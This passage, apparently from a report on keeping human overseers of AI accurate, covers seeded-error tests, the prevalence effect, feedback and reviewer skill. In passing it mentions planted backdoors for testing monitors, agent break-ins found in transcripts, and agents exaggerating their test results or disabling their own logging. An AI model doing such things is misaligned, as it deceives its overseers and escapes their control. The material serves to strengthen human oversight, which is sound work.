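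*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study of cabin bags, analysed 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners over four years. About 100 projections per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, as long as the average catch rate was below 90%. A reliability of 0.8 required between 159 and 324 projections, depending on the half-year, and 0.9 required between 357 and 728. The average screener saw 345 projections in six months.

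The number needed follows the Spearman–Brown formula. If a set of projections has reliability r, a set k times as large has this reliability:

k × r ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r]

If 100 projections give 0.7, then 200 give 0.82. The requirement rose over the four years because the screeners' catch rates rose, which left smaller differences between screeners to measure. The screeners may have become better at finding threats or come to recognise the images, and the data can't separate these explanations. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average catch rate approaches 90%.

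A reliable score could still measure the wrong thing, such as a talent for spotting projections. The same researchers therefore compared the scores with results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Each standard deviation increase in a screener's projection score was associated with nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. Screeners caught 79% of the items in covert tests, a lower share than in projections. The scores can therefore help distinguish better screeners from worse ones, but they overstate how many real threats a screener would find.

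They also leave out false alarms. At this airport the system recorded only the total number of bags that screeners rejected, and many of those contained too much liquid or a laptop that should have been in a separate tray. Hofer and Schwaninger found that cabin screeners' alarm rates on bags without a projection ranged from 0% to 19%. A screener with a high catch rate might therefore be skilled, or might just reject a lot of bags.

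Even with both rates, d′ can mislead. The usual formula assumes that impressions from faulty and sound items spread equally widely. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, finds that this fails for X-ray images, where impressions from harmless bags vary only about 0.6 times as much as those from bags with threats. An alternative measure, d_a, allows for the difference:

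d_a = √[2 ÷ (1 + s²)] × [z(catch rate) − s × z(false alarm rate)], where s is 0.6

For the reviewers in the running example, d_a is about 1.6. If one of them raised her catch rate from 60% to 80% purely by flagging on weaker evidence, her false alarm rate would rise from 4% to about 22%, rather than the 12% expected if d′ stayed constant. Her d′ would fall from 2.0 to 1.6, and a manager would conclude that she had become less skilled, although only her threshold had changed. Nobody has established which value of s suits AI outputs, but a company could estimate it by asking reviewers how confident they are in each judgment.

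### Test sets and proficiency samples

Breast screening services use test sets to measure how well radiologists read mammograms. Lewis, Borecky and colleagues (2022), in *Radiologist Self-training*, describe an Australian programme in which each set contains 60 mammograms, 20 of them showing cancer. Biopsies confirmed the cancers, and a negative report two years later confirmed the normal cases. Radiologists mark any suspicious areas and rate their confidence that each is cancer. Afterwards they can see what share of the cancers they caught, what share of the normal cases they correctly cleared, how they compare with other radiologists, and where each cancer was. A set takes about an hour and a half.

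A test set has two advantages over projection into live work. Everyone reads the same cases, so nobody gets an easier test by luck, and the normal cases reveal false alarms. But the radiologist knows she is taking a test, and a third of the cases are cancers, far more than in practice. Performance may also depend on the setting. Radiologists who worked for the national screening programme caught 84.5% of cancer cases when they took the test at a conference workshop and 78.2% at their own clinics. The gap may instead have arisen because keener or more expert radiologists chose the workshops, since 13 who did both showed no significant difference between the two settings.

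Clinical laboratories in the United States process samples whose results the assessor knows but the laboratory does not. Pistillo and colleagues point out that laboratories process these samples alongside real patients' samples and face sanctions if they don't take part. Each sample tests the whole process from arrival to report, including the machines, so this method is a better model for checking an oversight system than for scoring one person.

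An AI company could build a test set from faults its staff have already found and confirmed. These faults would be more realistic than invented ones, but the set would omit any faults that everyone had missed. The set would also need new cases whenever a new model made different mistakes.

### Planted errors in AI advice

In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose planting mistakes in the advice that people get from AI systems at work. They compare this to the fake scam emails that companies send to their own staff. An investigator first chooses a kind of mistake that is important but not obvious, and assesses the risk. The investigator then alters the AI advice by hand or with a hidden instruction to the model. In one example, a hidden instruction made GPT-4o mini wrongly answer a question about a heart sound that it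 usually gets right. People who report the mistake pass the drill. Those who accept it get a warning at first, and a training course if they keep doing so.

The proposal defines over-reliance as following AI advice on a problem that the person would have solved better alone. A failed drill doesn't quite show this, because the person might have got the answer wrong without AI as well. The investigator would also need to know how well that person does unaided on similar problems. A single drill is weak evidence too, since a doctor who catches 90% of such mistakes will still fail one drill in ten on average. Hunter and colleagues present no trial of their method.

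In the teaching study, Dong and colleagues changed some of the AI judge's scores by at least two points before the experts saw them. They discarded planted errors that the experts could not fairly have checked from the video, which left 26. The experts knew that the AI judge could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores.

The experts caught 44% of the planted errors, with a false alarm rate of 10% on scores that were about right. That corresponds to a d′ of about 1.1, well below the 2.0 in the running example. They caught more of the larger errors, finding 29% of those off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. A company could therefore raise its reviewers' catch rate by planting larger errors, so results from different months are comparable only if the mix of errors stays the same.

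"Caught" here means that an expert gave the AI score one of the two lowest ratings for agreement. The experts seldom acted on their doubts. They revised their own scores in 21% of cases where the AI score was a planted error and in 17% where it was about right. Since they had already scored the videos alone, many may have had no reason to change their scores. A reviewer who doubts a draft report but signs it anyway prevents no harm, so a company needs to decide before it starts measuring whether a catch means noticing the fault or stopping it.

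### Testing AI monitors and people together

Pistillo and colleagues propose that AI companies plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, throughout the work of their AI agents. The companies would then report the share of flaws that gets past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers behind them. Apollo Research has already tested monitoring software at Anthropic and OpenAI this way, by planting failures of varying severity in real records of agents' work. But by November 2026 nobody had published such a test of the human reviewers. Pistillo and colleagues also suggest that companies occasionally put a flawed AI proposal to the people who authorise major decisions, such as deploying a model, and count how often they overrule it.

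A combined figure shows how well the whole system works but not where it fails. To find out which stage to improve, the company has to record what happened at each one. It would also have to plant some flaws directly among the cases that people read, because they read so few of the flagged transcripts that most flaws planted at the start might never reach a reviewer.

The small number of cases that people read also limits how precise such a test can be. If 3% of the roughly 50 cases that people at Anthropic read each week contained a planted flaw, the team would see about 78 planted flaws in a year. If the team caught 60% of them, the test would measure its catch rate to within about 11 percentage points. If five people shared the work, each would see about 16 planted flaws, and the margin for each person would be about 24 points. Monitors would need separate test sessions to get useful individual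 scores.

### How many seeded errors a score needs

These margins come from a standard formula. If a person's true catch rate is p and she sees n seeded errors, her measured rate will fall within the following distance of p about 95% of the time:

margin = 1.96 × √[p × (1 − p) ÷ n]

For a catch rate of 60% and ten seeded errors, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.24 ÷ 10), or about 30 points. The table also shows reliability, assuming that reviewers' true catch rates average 60%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The last column is for a hypothetical reviewer who checks 500 outputs a month, of which 3%, or 15, contain a seeded error.

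| Seeded errors per reviewer | 95% margin (points) | Reliability | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±30 | 0.30 | 3 weeks |
| 50 | ±14 | 0.68 | 3 months |
| 100 | ±10 | 0.81 | 7 months |
| 200 | ±7 | 0.90 | 13 months |

The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of errors, so halving it takes four times as many errors. False alarm rates are much easier to measure, because most outputs are sound. If a reviewer's false alarm rate is 4%, one month of her work is enough to measure it to within about two percentage points, provided someone checks her flags.

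Small samples make rankings close to meaningless. When 40 equally good reviewers each see only ten errors, luck alone spreads their scores widely. When reviewers do differ, the ranking may put them in the wrong order. A reviewer who catches 70% of errors on average will score below one who catches 60% about a quarter of the time if each sees ten errors, and about an eighth of the time if each sees 50.

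A manager who has only a small sample can correct for luck by moving each score towards the team average. The estimate is the reliability times the person's score, plus one minus the reliability times the team average. For a reviewer who caught three errors out of ten, this is 0.30 × 30% + 0.70 × 60%, or 51%. She is probably somewhat below average, but her result does not justify sending her on a course.

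### Individual or team results

The clinical trials suggest giving people their own data, even though such data are noisy. Cochrane found larger effects when feedback showed the recipient's own results than when it showed the team's. This finding comes from an exploratory comparison across trials, so programmes that used individual data may also have differed in other ways. Still, the finding has plausible explanations. *Audit and group feedback in nursing home physician groups* cites research in which individual feedback made people more willing to accept the results and plan a response. Doctors often struggle to see how a group's figures relate to their own work, and several groups in that study asked for more detailed results. Self-assessment can't replace individual data, because the poorest performers tend to judge themselves least accurately.

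Records show what a clinician prescribed or which tests she ordered in every relevant case, but individual data on overseers are much scarcer. Ten seeded errors for each of the 40 reviewers make 400 for the team, enough to estimate the team's catch rate to within five percentage points, but each reviewer's own rate only to within 30. The company could report the team's rate every month and each reviewer's rate every six months, when she has seen about 90 seeded errors and the margin of error has fallen to 10 points. It could give her the rate and its margin, but no rank. If a low score would lead to compulsory training or affect pay, the airport research suggests waiting until the scores have a reliability of at least 0.8.

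### Removing seeded errors and avoiding suspicion

A projected bomb exists only on the airport screener's screen, but a false statement planted in a medical report could reach a patient. The safest arrangement is to plant the error in a copy and hold back the original until the reviewer has decided. Whatever she decides, the system discards the copy and returns the original for review, since it may contain a real fault. Airport screeners have to look at the bag again for the same reason. Planted code should stay where nobody can merge it into a working product, and ratings of planted answers should stay out of the data used to train a model.

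Hunter and colleagues add precautions for drills run during live work. Managers should schedule drills away from emergencies, and staff may need the power to suspend a drill. After each drill, investigators should check whether anyone acted on the false advice and repair any harm. The less certain it is that a drill can be stopped in time, the stronger the case for running it in a separate test environment, although people may behave less naturally there. Hunter and colleagues rule out live drills for nuclear command and control.

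Pistillo and colleagues expect tests with seeded errors to overstate real detection, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test. Reviewers may suspect one because planted errors can look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, report that about one in six projected threats has a visible flaw, such as a bomb that appears to pass through the heel of a shoe. When 83 screeners searched 600 images, threats that lined up badly with the objects around them were easier to find, but the effect on the overall score was small. The researchers estimate that without this flaw, screeners at the airport would have missed 12.8% of projected threats instead of 11.7%.

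The flaws were much more common among loose items in a tray (45%) than in bags (7%), so the researchers recommend projecting threats into moderately full bags. Similarly, a company could plant errors in outputs of ordinary length and complexity and base them on mistakes its models have made. Errors that a model writes on request may share a style that reviewers learn to recognise. If reviewers catch a much larger share of the seeded errors than of the real errors an expert finds when re-reviewing a sample, the seeded errors are probably too easy to spot.

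Secrecy can also do harm. Hunter and colleagues warn that staff who expect a trick at any moment may become anxious, start to reject good advice, or turn to AI tools that their employer doesn't monitor. They recommend a debriefing after each drill to explain its purpose. Airports tell screeners that projections occur and reveal each one immediately, and the scores still predict who will find a real weapon. A company can probably do the same by telling overseers that it plants errors and roughly how often, but not where.

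## Keeping overseers accurate when errors are rare

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, even if each one is just as easy to see. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Because of it, a reviewer who catches 80% of the errors in a test set where a third of the outputs contain one may catch a far smaller share in her ordinary work, where only one output in 50 does.

### The prevalence effect

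In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked volunteers to search for targets in cluttered images, similar to luggage X-rays, and varied how often a target was present. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did, according to *The Impact of Target Base Rate on Training and Transfer of Learning* (Madhavan, Gonzalez and Brown, 2013).

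Wolfe and a larger team saw the effect again in 2007, when volunteers searched simulated X-rays of bags for guns and knives. The volunteers missed a considerably larger share of the weapons when 2% of bags contained one than when 50% did. Training doesn't prevent the effect. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) note that radiologists and newly trained airport screeners also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, as drivers do with road hazards.

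When targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and need more evidence before they call something a target.

### Why this is mainly a change of criterion

On average, rarity doesn't reduce d′, the measure of how well people tell targets from harmless items. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a condition with rare targets (1% to 30% of trials) and one with targets in about half of trials. When targets were rare, the criterion rose by 1.8 standard deviations, while the difference in d′ was 0.13 standard deviations and could easily have been chance.

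The figure of 1.8 is probably too high. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can happen when researchers publish only striking results, and more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons lacked the data needed for the analysis. The direction of the shift is much more certain, because the prediction interval for a new study includes only shifts toward a higher criterion.

The running example shows how much a change of criterion can do. Each reviewer has a d′ of 2.0 and a criterion of 0.75, which gives a catch rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 4%. Suppose she starts to flag on slightly weaker evidence and her criterion falls to 0.5. The formulas for d′ and the criterion, turned round, give her new rates:

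catch rate = Φ(d′ ÷ 2 − criterion) = Φ(0.5) = 69%

false alarm rate = Φ(−d′ ÷ 2 − criterion) = Φ(−1.5) = 6.7%

Here Φ converts a position on the standard bell curve back into a proportion. She now catches about one more fault and raises about 13 more false alarms a month. If impressions of AI outputs vary as unequally as impressions of X-ray images do, she would raise about 25 more false alarms instead.

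An improvement equal to Cochrane's average odds ratio of 1.47 would also raise a catch rate of 60% to 69%. A feedback programme could therefore match the average clinical result by leading reviewers to flag more outputs, without making them better at recognising faults. To reach 69% with the false alarm rate still at 4%, the reviewer would have to raise her d′, a measure of how well she distinguishes faulty outputs from sound ones, from 2.0 to 2.25.

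Flagging on weaker evidence may still be right. In this example, it adds about 14 false alarms for each extra fault caught, so it is worthwhile if a missed fault does more harm than 14 false alarms.

### Retraining with a burst of frequent targets

The prevalence effect has proved hard to remove. In 2007 Wolfe's team tried seven remedies, including slowing people down and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one helped people detect more rare targets, and it also raised false alarms.

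The successful remedy was brief retraining. Volunteers searched for rare targets without feedback, as people usually do at work. Partway through, they did a set of trials in which half the images contained a target, and they learned after each response whether it was right. When they went back to searching for rare targets without feedback, they found more of them than they would have without the retraining.

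Newly trained airport screeners responded similarly. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes how they searched five sets of X-rayed bags for guns, knives and bombs. Banned objects were rare in every set except the fourth. The screeners did better on that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, when the objects were rare again. The experiment shows a benefit that lasted one more set, and practice may explain part of it.

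*How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022) provides better evidence on how long the effect lasts. People using a phone app judged whether photographs showed melanoma (a skin cancer) or a harmless mole. The images came in blocks of 80, of which either 50% or 20% were melanomas, with or without feedback after each image. When people received feedback, a block with 50% melanomas made them more willing to report cancer in the next block, and a block with 20% made them less willing. Blocks without feedback had no significant effect on the next one, and d′ hardly changed in any condition.

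The shift was as strong in the second half of the next block as in the first, and it didn't fade when people waited hours or days between blocks. But Wolfe followed it through only 80 more images, and even the "rare" cancers appeared in a fifth of them. A reviewer who checks 500 outputs a month would get through 80 in less than four days' work. A company that tried retraining would have to repeat it and test how often it was needed.

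Becker and colleagues compared giving practice trials in a single burst with scattering them through the work. They asked 102 students to look for a letter T among 12 shapes, most of them Ls. Each student did 250 ordinary trials, 10% of which contained a T, both with and without 50 extra practice trials that gave feedback. Some students got the practice trials in one burst, and half of those trials contained a T. For the other students, the practice trials were scattered at random and all contained a T. Both arrangements raised the catch rate on the ordinary trials, with no significant difference between them.

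The students' false alarms did not increase, and Becker and colleagues conclude that the practice improved discrimination rather than lowering the criterion. Eye tracking in a later experiment suggested that students looked more readily at shapes resembling the practised target. These findings conflict with the usual explanation, but perhaps only because the tasks differ. Anyone who looks straight at a T can recognise it, so most misses come from failing to look at it. People who look straight at a skin lesion, or at a doubtful claim in an AI-written report, still have to decide whether something is wrong, so their criterion matters more.

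The same difference may explain a disagreement about feedback. Becker and colleagues found that extra targets helped mainly by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone did not account for the benefit. People who find Ts can see that Ts are common, but people judging moles learn how common cancer is only if someone tells them the answers. That would explain why feedback was necessary in Wolfe's skin study. Subtle AI errors are more like skin cancers than Ts, so a burst for reviewers should probably include feedback.

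The experiments suggest two further precautions:

- **Cover every kind of fault that matters.** In a later experiment by Becker and colleagues, students looked for two different letters, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often it had appeared in the practice trials. Practice on invented citations might do little for a reviewer's ability to spot arithmetic errors.
- **Include plenty of sound outputs.** Madhavan and colleagues trained students on bags of which 100%, 50% or 20% contained a weapon, then tested them on unfamiliar weapons in 20% of bags. Students who had seen a weapon in every training bag wrongly flagged 42% of harmless bags in the test. The figure was 19% after training at 50%, and 2% after training at 20%. In a further study that gave every group the same number of weapons to find, training on weapons in every bag still raised false alarms but no longer raised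 the catch rate.

Seeded errors scattered through live work might help as much as a burst, but they would have to be common. With the scattered trials included, a quarter of the images that Becker's students saw contained a target. To reach that share, a company would have to add about 153 seeded errors a month to each reviewer's 500 outputs. A weekly burst of 20 outputs, ten of them faulty, would add only about 87 outputs a month. Airports project threats into only 1% to 4% of bags, which is enough to measure screeners but may be too few to change how they search.

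Another option is to have a second person check the same work. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, an experiment on breast screening, found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image. A company that already has two people review each output may therefore improve its catch rate little by adding seeded errors.

### Feedback can cause misses

In the retraining experiments, feedback helped because it was given while targets were frequent. Feedback on rare targets can make people miss more of them.

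Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, tested how people's judgements of coloured dots change when one colour becomes rare. Volunteers saw one dot at a time, somewhere between blue and purple, and said whether it was blue. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end of the range. That share then dropped to a tenth for the next 400, and nobody told the volunteers. Each person did the task once with feedback after every dot and once without. With feedback, they called fewer of the ambiguous dots blue once blue dots became rare, and they also missed some of the bluest. Without feedback, they called more dots blue. Their ability to tell blue from purple stayed much the same in both cases.

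The researchers think people respond to the evidence they have about their own judgments. Without feedback, a volunteer notices that she seldom says "blue" any more, suspects she has become too strict, and relaxes her standard. With feedback, she sees her mistakes. When blue dots are rare, she has many more chances to raise a false alarm than to miss a blue dot, so most of her mistakes are false alarms and she becomes stricter.

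Experiments with other materials have confirmed the effect of feedback more consistently than the opposite drift:

| What people judged | With feedback, when targets became rarer | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Blue or purple dots | Stricter | Less strict |
| Rounded or bumpy shapes | Stricter | Less strict, unless they had just had feedback |
| Letter T among Ls | More misses | More false alarms, no reliable change in misses |
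| Skin lesions | Stricter | No significant change |
| Blood cells | Stricter | No significant change |

The letter experiment is from *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026). The blood-cell study, *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025), is the most relevant to professional overseers because it compared 25 novices with 21 people who examined blood samples for a living. Both groups looked for blast cells, which can be a sign of leukaemia. When the share of blast cells fell from 50% to 20%, feedback made both groups stricter, though the professionals shifted less. Feedback did not improve d′ in either group.

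Caruso and colleagues' pooled results also show that the criterion shifted by about one standard deviation more in studies that gave feedback after every trial than in studies that gave none, although the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 1.86). Summaries at the end of each block, which are closer to a performance report, had no reliable effect on the shift. However, all six results for summaries came from a single publication, which is too little evidence to assume that periodic reports are safe.

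*When experience does not promote expertise* tested security professionals on rare fake IDs. It reports that explicit feedback shifted people's threshold for calling an ID fake, and concludes that the data do not support feedback as a remedy for missed fakes.

Withholding feedback doesn't solve the problem either. In the blood-cell paper, Lyu and colleagues point out that people still miss rare targets more often without feedback if they already know that targets are rare. This happened with specialists reading medical images at their usual prevalence, and with volunteers whom researchers had told the prevalence in advance. Most people who oversee AI outputs also know that errors are rare.

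### Feedback drawn only from real faults

In one month, a reviewer in the running example misses four faults and raises 20 false alarms. If she learned the truth about every output, five of every six corrections would be for flagging a sound output. In practice the feedback would be even more one-sided, because companies seldom check the outputs that a reviewer passes. She would learn that 20 of her 26 flags were wrong but nothing about the four misses, and would naturally respond by flagging less.

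How far might she go? *False Feedback Increases Detection of Low-Prevalence Targets in Visual Search* (2012) suggests that people try to make about as many misses as false alarms. For someone with a d′ of 2.0, that would have these results:

| Prevalence | Criterion at which misses equal false alarms | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 84% |
| 10% | 0.72 | 61% |
| 2% | 1.25 | 40% |
| 0.1% | 2.13 | 13% |

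At a prevalence of 2%, the reviewer would have six misses and six false alarms a month. Across the team, missed faults would rise from 160 to 240. But her accuracy would improve from about 95% to 98%, so she and her manager might think the feedback was working. These figures follow from a hypothesis about what people aim for and are not a forecast. Wolfe's volunteers in 2005 still found 70% of targets at a prevalence of 1%.

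The researchers tested that hypothesis by falsely telling volunteers that they had missed targets. The volunteers then found more of the real targets but raised more false alarms. A company shouldn't copy this, because it means lying to staff, who would stop believing the feedback once they found out. Seeded errors can give reviewers truthful feedback about what they missed.

Reviewers also have few faults to learn from. *You shall not pass*, another study of fake IDs, argues that people who see few fakes get fewer error signals to direct their attention to the features that matter. Ten real faults a month, spread over several kinds of error, might give a reviewer one or two examples of each. The company would do better to add seeded errors to the feedback and to report misses alongside false alarms, ideally against a target for each.

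Radiologists who follow up the women they recall for further tests get similarly one-sided feedback, because they learn which of their alarms were false but not which cancers they missed. In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, Molins, Macià and colleagues (2008) gave radiologists in Spain the same 200 mammograms, 30 of which showed cancer. Of the 21 radiologists who routinely read mammograms, 18 worked in teams that followed up every woman they recalled.

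Those 18 had higher specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared (odds ratio 1.37, 95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.85). Their sensitivity was no higher (odds ratio 0.98). One would expect this if feedback about false alarms led people to raise fewer of them.

But the study shows only an association. It can't establish that the feedback caused the difference, because nobody assigned the radiologists to teams at random. Teams that follow up their patients may also have better training or more careful colleagues. Only three radiologists lacked follow-up, so their individual habits could account for the result. The raw difference in specificity was two percentage points (66% against 64%), and it became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for characteristics such as age and workload.

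The finding about sensitivity is weaker still, because the confidence interval for its odds ratio runs from 0.43 to 2.27. The three radiologists without follow-up caught 81% of cancers. Against that baseline, the interval is consistent with a catch rate anywhere from about 65% to 91% for radiologists with follow-up. Follow-up might therefore have improved cancer detection, harmed it or done nothing. A trial that assigned some teams to receive feedback on missed cancers as well as false alarms could distinguish between these possibilities.

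### Monitors and extremely rare faults

Serious problems in AI activity can be far rarer than anything in these experiments. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts found four break-ins, or about one in 120 million. People who read flagged transcripts see problems more often, because software first filters out most of the harmless activity. Suppose one transcript in 100,000 contains a serious problem, and the software flags 80% of those and 0.1% of the rest. About 0.8% of the flagged transcripts would contain a serious problem. Sending people only the highest-priority flags should raise that share further, if the software ranks them well.

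Caruso and colleagues found that most studies of rare targets used a prevalence between 2% and 5%, and that few went below 1%. One exception is *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, which used data from millions of searches in Airport Scanner, a smartphone game. Players were very poor at finding extremely rare items. Professionals may do better than these players, but the result gives no reason to think the prevalence effect stops at 1%.

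The frequency of each kind of fault also matters. About 0.5% of screening mammograms show cancer, but architectural distortion, one sign of cancer, appears in fewer than 0.05%. Similarly, a person monitoring an AI agent might often see it exaggerate its test results and almost never see it disable its own logging. Frequent practice at spotting exaggerated results wouldn't necessarily prepare that person to spot disabled logging.

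A monitor would learn very little from real cases. If she reads 50 flagged transcripts a week and 0.8% of them contain a serious problem, she will see one every two and a half weeks on average. She will seldom find out when she has dismissed a real problem, so nearly all her feedback will be about flags she rightly dismissed or needlessly escalated. Both kinds of feedback would encourage her to dismiss more flags.

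Planting flaws in 3% of the cases would help to measure a monitor's catch rate, but total prevalence would still be under 4%, well within the range where people miss rare targets. The case for separate bursts of practice, with known faults in about half of the transcripts and feedback on each one, is therefore strongest for monitors. This practice would be slow, since a session of 20 transcripts would take as long as two days of ordinary reading. The sessions could also serve as the separate tests needed to score individual monitors, although a catch rate measured at 50% prevalence would probably overstate the rate in live work. The evidence for such practice comes from experiments with images, so its benefit for people who read agents' transcripts is a prediction.

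A company could also ask its monitors to escalate on weaker evidence. Wolfe cites experiments in which instructions given before a task changed people's criterion. This would add few false alarms, because monitors read so few cases. If a monitor had the same d′ and criterion as the reviewers in the running example, lowering her criterion from 0.75 to 0.5 would add only about one a week.

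## Finding out why overseers miss errors

Rare errors are easier to miss, but people miss common errors too. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Four of the seven figures that counted towards participants' scores were wrong. Participants still accepted the wrong figure 69% of the time when spotting the error required applying one of the task's rules.

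These people would have learned from a performance report that they missed errors, but not how to apply the rule. Feedback works only if the recipient acts on it, so it can fix only what she is able to change. Brown, Gude and colleagues (2019), in *Clinical Performance Feedback Intervention Theory (CP-FIT)*, reached a similar conclusion from 65 papers based on interviews with, or observations of, health professionals who received feedback. Their theory describes feedback as a cycle that runs from choosing a goal and collecting data to accepting the result, forming an intention and acting on it. If one step fails, the cycle stops. Feedback works better on goals that recipients believe they control, and professionals have a limited capacity to engage with it. This evidence explains why feedback may fail, but it can't show how often each reason applies.

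An overseer may miss errors because she doesn't know how many she misses, lacks the skill to recognise them, lacks time or evidence, finds them burdensome to correct, or trusts the AI too much. Several of these can be true at once. Clinical experience suggests that feedback alone will mainly help overseers who don't know how many errors they miss.

### Not knowing that performance is poor

Health professionals often overestimate their own performance, by around 20% to 30% according to research cited in *Knowledge translation of research findings*. Audit and feedback corrects this mistake directly, so it should help people who could do better but don't realise they need to.

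People who oversee AI agents can be just as mistaken. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks each with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a defect that the built-in checks didn't detect. Participants fixed the defect in only 28 of the 71 such tasks for which there were results. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was nearly as high when they missed a defect as when they fixed one.

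After the researchers showed participants their results halfway through, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, while their average confidence barely moved, from 4.17 to 4.09. One participant, who had failed a task that seemed to go well, suspected a trap and checked more thoroughly afterwards, which is how feedback is meant to work. But everyone received feedback, so practice could also explain the improvement. Participants made extra checks about as often in both halves of the study, and they improved mainly by choosing more relevant checks and interpreting the results better. If the feedback helped, it didn't make their confidence more accurate. A manager therefore can't rely on a reviewer's confidence to judge whether that reviewer needs feedback or has learned from it.

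### Lacking the skill

There is less reason to expect feedback to help when the problem is skill, because in clinical trials it seems to work less well on complex behaviour. The skill required can vary greatly within one job, as Beck and colleagues' results show. People caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and 77% of figures from the wrong cell of the table, but only 31% of errors that broke a rule about what counted as a valid figure, although the rules were on every screen. A reviewer's overall catch rate would hide this difference, so a company should report catch rates separately for each kind of error.

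In the programming study, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so these figures are rough. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, which suggests that people don't learn to check an agent's work just by using one often.

Dissanayake and colleagues also traced how far participants got in each task. Their counts show where the 43 failures occurred:

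| What happened | Failures |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory check | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal this, because the total should be zero, but rerunning the example supplied with the task would not. In 29 of the 43 failures, the participant never tested any specific risk like this. If these participants learn only that they miss defects, they may just rerun the example more often. They need to know what to test, which they might learn from training or from seeing the right answers.

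The table can't fully separate skill from effort, because some of the 23 people who checked in a general way may have known how to design a better test but not bothered. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and didn't seem to call for as much effort.

### Lacking time or evidence

Reading feedback adds to people's workload. *Effectiveness of Enhanced Performance Feedback on Appropriate Use of Blood Transfusions* reports two trials of improved feedback to hospitals, neither of which increased appropriate transfusions compared with standard feedback. In about one in five of the randomised clusters, staff never downloaded their reports. *IMPlementing IMProved Asthma self-management as RouTine (IMP2ART) in UK primary care* describes the pilot of an asthma care programme in which most of the people interviewed had not studied their reports. One doctor said of the latest report, "It's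 on my to do list". If overseers miss errors because they are overloaded, monthly reports will probably make little difference unless managers respond by reducing the workload.

More time may not be enough either. In the programming study, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. The extra time may have helped them find the defect, but they also needed time to fix it afterwards.

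Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) ran a better test in *Confirmation Bias*. They gave 106 freelancers 48 difficult questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw an answer from GPT-4, a model from 2023, and knew that the model was usually but not always right. They spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half of them also received suggestions from the model about what to look up.

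Participants answered 74% of questions correctly without the model's suggestions and 73% with them. They would have scored 75% by accepting every answer the model gave. After their research, they were more confident in both its right and wrong answers, though their confidence rose less for the wrong ones. Many had found nothing that contradicted the model and took this as support. They had time and access to evidence, but they didn't know enough about the subjects to find the evidence that mattered.

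People can also miss errors because they lack information they would know how to use. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which additional information about the case improved professional radiologists' performance, but an AI's predictions did not improve it on average. A company whose reviewers see only a draft report might therefore gain more by giving them the source documents than by telling them how often they are wrong.

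Making evidence easier to reach doesn't guarantee that people will use it well. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the display people use to review an agent's work on the web. The standard display listed every step and screenshot. The new one added a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant steps. Twelve people each judged eight of the agent's answers, four with each display.

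Participants took an average of 230 seconds to correctly reject a wrong answer with the new display and 271 seconds with the old one. Their accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the old one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. With only 12 participants, the study can't rule out a useful gain in accuracy, and even the gain in speed is uncertain.

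The checklist's design may explain the higher confidence. It relied on the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as complete still got a green tick. In an earlier test, several people accepted wrong answers because the agent's overall process looked reasonable. A company that summarises an agent's work for its reviewers should therefore include evidence that doesn't come from the agent.

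### Finding correction costly

An overseer may suspect an error and still let it through because correcting it takes effort. Beck and colleagues tested this by requiring half their participants to type the correct figure whenever they flagged a figure as wrong. These participants flagged fewer figures and missed more errors, but also raised fewer false alarms. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for those who only had to flag, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics and time on the task.

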